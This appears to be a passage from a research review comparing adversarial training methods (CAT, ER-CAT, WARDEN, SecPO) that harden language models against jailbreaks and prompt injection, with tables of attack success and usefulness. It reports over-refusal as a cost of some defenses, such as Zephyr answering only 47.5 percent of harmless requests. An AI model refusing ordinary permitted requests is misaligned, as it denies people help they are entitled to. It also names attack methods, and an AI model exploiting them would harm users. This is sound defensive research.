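Experiments on the radius are inconclusive. Xhonneux and colleagues write in their main text that larger radii made Gemma more robust and less useful, but in their appendix they describe the opposite trend. As the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, the loss under GCG fell from about 15 to near zero, which would mean less robustness.

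It is also unclear how much the embedding matrix matters. Xhonneux and colleagues updated only small matrices added to the linear layers, so the embedding matrix apparently stayed fixed. CAT still worked, so it doesn't seem to depend on improving the embedding matrix.

### ER-CAT

From the bound, Fu and Wang derived a penalty on the spread of the singular values:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\gamma\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

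The experiment compared ER-CAT with CAT on six chat models and six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts for each jailbreak prompt. Four of the attacks, including GCG, append a suffix, and the other two, PAIR and DeepInception, work on the whole prompt. The table shows the average success rate over the six attacks. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length. All figures are percentages.

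| Model | Attack success, original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate, original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

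Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance of robustness and usefulness. It is much more useful but slightly less robust on Vicuna and Mistral, and more robust but slightly less useful on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. On Llama 3.1 it does worse on both measures, with a large drop in win rate, and on Gemma the two methods are nearly equal.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The loss on harmful requests had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Fu and Wang did not report a run with the 0.1 weight and no penalty. When they varied the penalty's own weight from 0.2 to 1, the results showed no clear trend.

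The table is stronger evidence for CAT itself, which lowered the average attack success rate on all six models. But some of that robustness came with a severe loss of usefulness. PAIR succeeded on only 12.2 percent of requests against the newer CAT version of Mistral, compared with 77.5 percent against Xhonneux and colleagues' version, but the newer version's win rate had fallen from 91 to 16 percent.

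### Giving more weight to hard examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the embedding attack unchanged and altered how training combines its results. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all harmful requests, so a few requests on which the model is still easy to attack may have little influence. The new method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average that any reweighting of the examples could produce, as long as the new weights stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of r from equal weights. This is equivalent to minimising:

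$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{L}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]$$

WARDEN effectively weights each example in proportion to exp(L/(λ+κ)), where L is the example's adversarial loss and κ is a small constant that keeps the computation stable. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88 percent of the weight when λ+κ is 1 and 55 percent when it is 10. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model or solves for the best value at every step.

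The gains were largest where the original method had left the most weaknesses. On Mistral, the average success rate of four attacks against CAPO fell from 44.1 to 20.6 percent, while the model stayed about as useful. The rate against CAT fell from 10.0 to about 5.7 percent. Other gains came with over-refusal. On Zephyr, the success rate against CAPO fell from 22.6 to 12.1 percent, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5 to 47.5 percent. On Llama 3, one version cut the success rate against CAT from 6.3 percent to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100 to 65 percent.

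Zhang, Birrell and colleagues used 40 requests and four kinds of attack: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. They left out PAIR, TAP and PAP, the rewriting attacks that CAT resists poorly. WARDEN can make better use of the shifts the search finds, but it doesn't extend the search to new wordings. Its developers acknowledge that reweighting does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

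### A negative result on prompt injection

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding attacks as a low-compute way to train Llama 3.1 8B against prompt injection, but gave them up. They started from Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains the model on ordinary tasks with an unrelated instruction pasted into the data. The model learns to prefer an answer to the user's task, y_w, over an answer to the injected instruction, y_l. This static text training uses a few fixed templates and does not search for attacks.

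The embedding version inserted ten adjustable vectors into the injected text and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. Three positions and two step counts gave six configurations. The table shows attack success on 9,160 test examples and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, both in percent. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 98.1 percent of the examples.

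| Position of the vectors | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (static text training) | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Random gaps | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Random gaps | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

No configuration did better than static text, and the two that came closest lost 8 and 21 points on MMLU-Pro. The jailbreak experiments, which seem to contradict this result, differed in the task, the loss, the size of the shifts and the attacks used for testing.

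The task may account for part of the difference. One refusal is correct for every harmful request, so a model can gain robustness to jailbreaks by refusing more readily. Refusing more often would not help against an injection, because the model still has to read the data that contains the attack and complete the user's task, which has a different answer each time. Adversarial training can still work for this task, since Chen, Peng and colleagues succeeded at it with text attacks.

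All seven defended models in the table used the same loss, DPO, so the loss alone cannot explain why the embedding versions did worse than static text. It may still have limited them. DPO and the new SecPO loss share one formula:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{f_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})}-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{f_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

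Here σ is the logistic function, and x_inj is the input with the injection. In DPO, the original model f₀ also receives the injected input, so x_ref = x_inj. The original model tends to follow the injection, and DPO discourages the new model from moving far from that behaviour. SecPO gives the original model the clean input instead. CAPO does much the same, and Xhonneux and colleagues report that training became unstable in the DPO setting when the original model received the attack. So the embedding runs used a kind of loss that earlier work had found unsuitable. They also lacked CAT's ordinary conversations, which may be why accuracy fell so far.

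The effect of the radius is hard to judge, because Chen, Peng and colleagues state no limit on how far the inserted vectors can move. Their optimiser changes each number by roughly 0.0005 per step, so ten steps can move a vector of 4,096 numbers by about 0.3. Doubling the steps improved security and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy at every position. A longer search might therefore beat static text on security, but it would probably reduce accuracy too much. A more basic difference from CAT is that the method adds new vectors and leaves the embeddings of the existing text unchanged.

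The best explanation is that the six configurations were tested only on fixed templates, much like those in the static training, which left at most 1.8 points to gain. Other experiments by Chen, Peng and colleagues show that this test reveals little. The next table compares static training with adversarial training on text, in which a language model searched for strong injections. Genetic, TAP and PISmith are adaptive attacks. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

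| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Loss | Fixed templates | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | DPO | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Adversarial text | DPO | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Adversarial text | SecPO | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

Adversarial text training with DPO also scored slightly worse than static training on the fixed templates, yet it cut the success rates of the adaptive attacks by more than half. Its attack success rate on the templates was 2.3 percent, almost the same as the 2.2 percent of the two best embedding configurations, for which Chen, Peng and colleagues report no adaptive tests. Their result shows that this form of embedding training does not help against simple injections and can damage the model, but leaves open whether it would help against an attacker who adapts.
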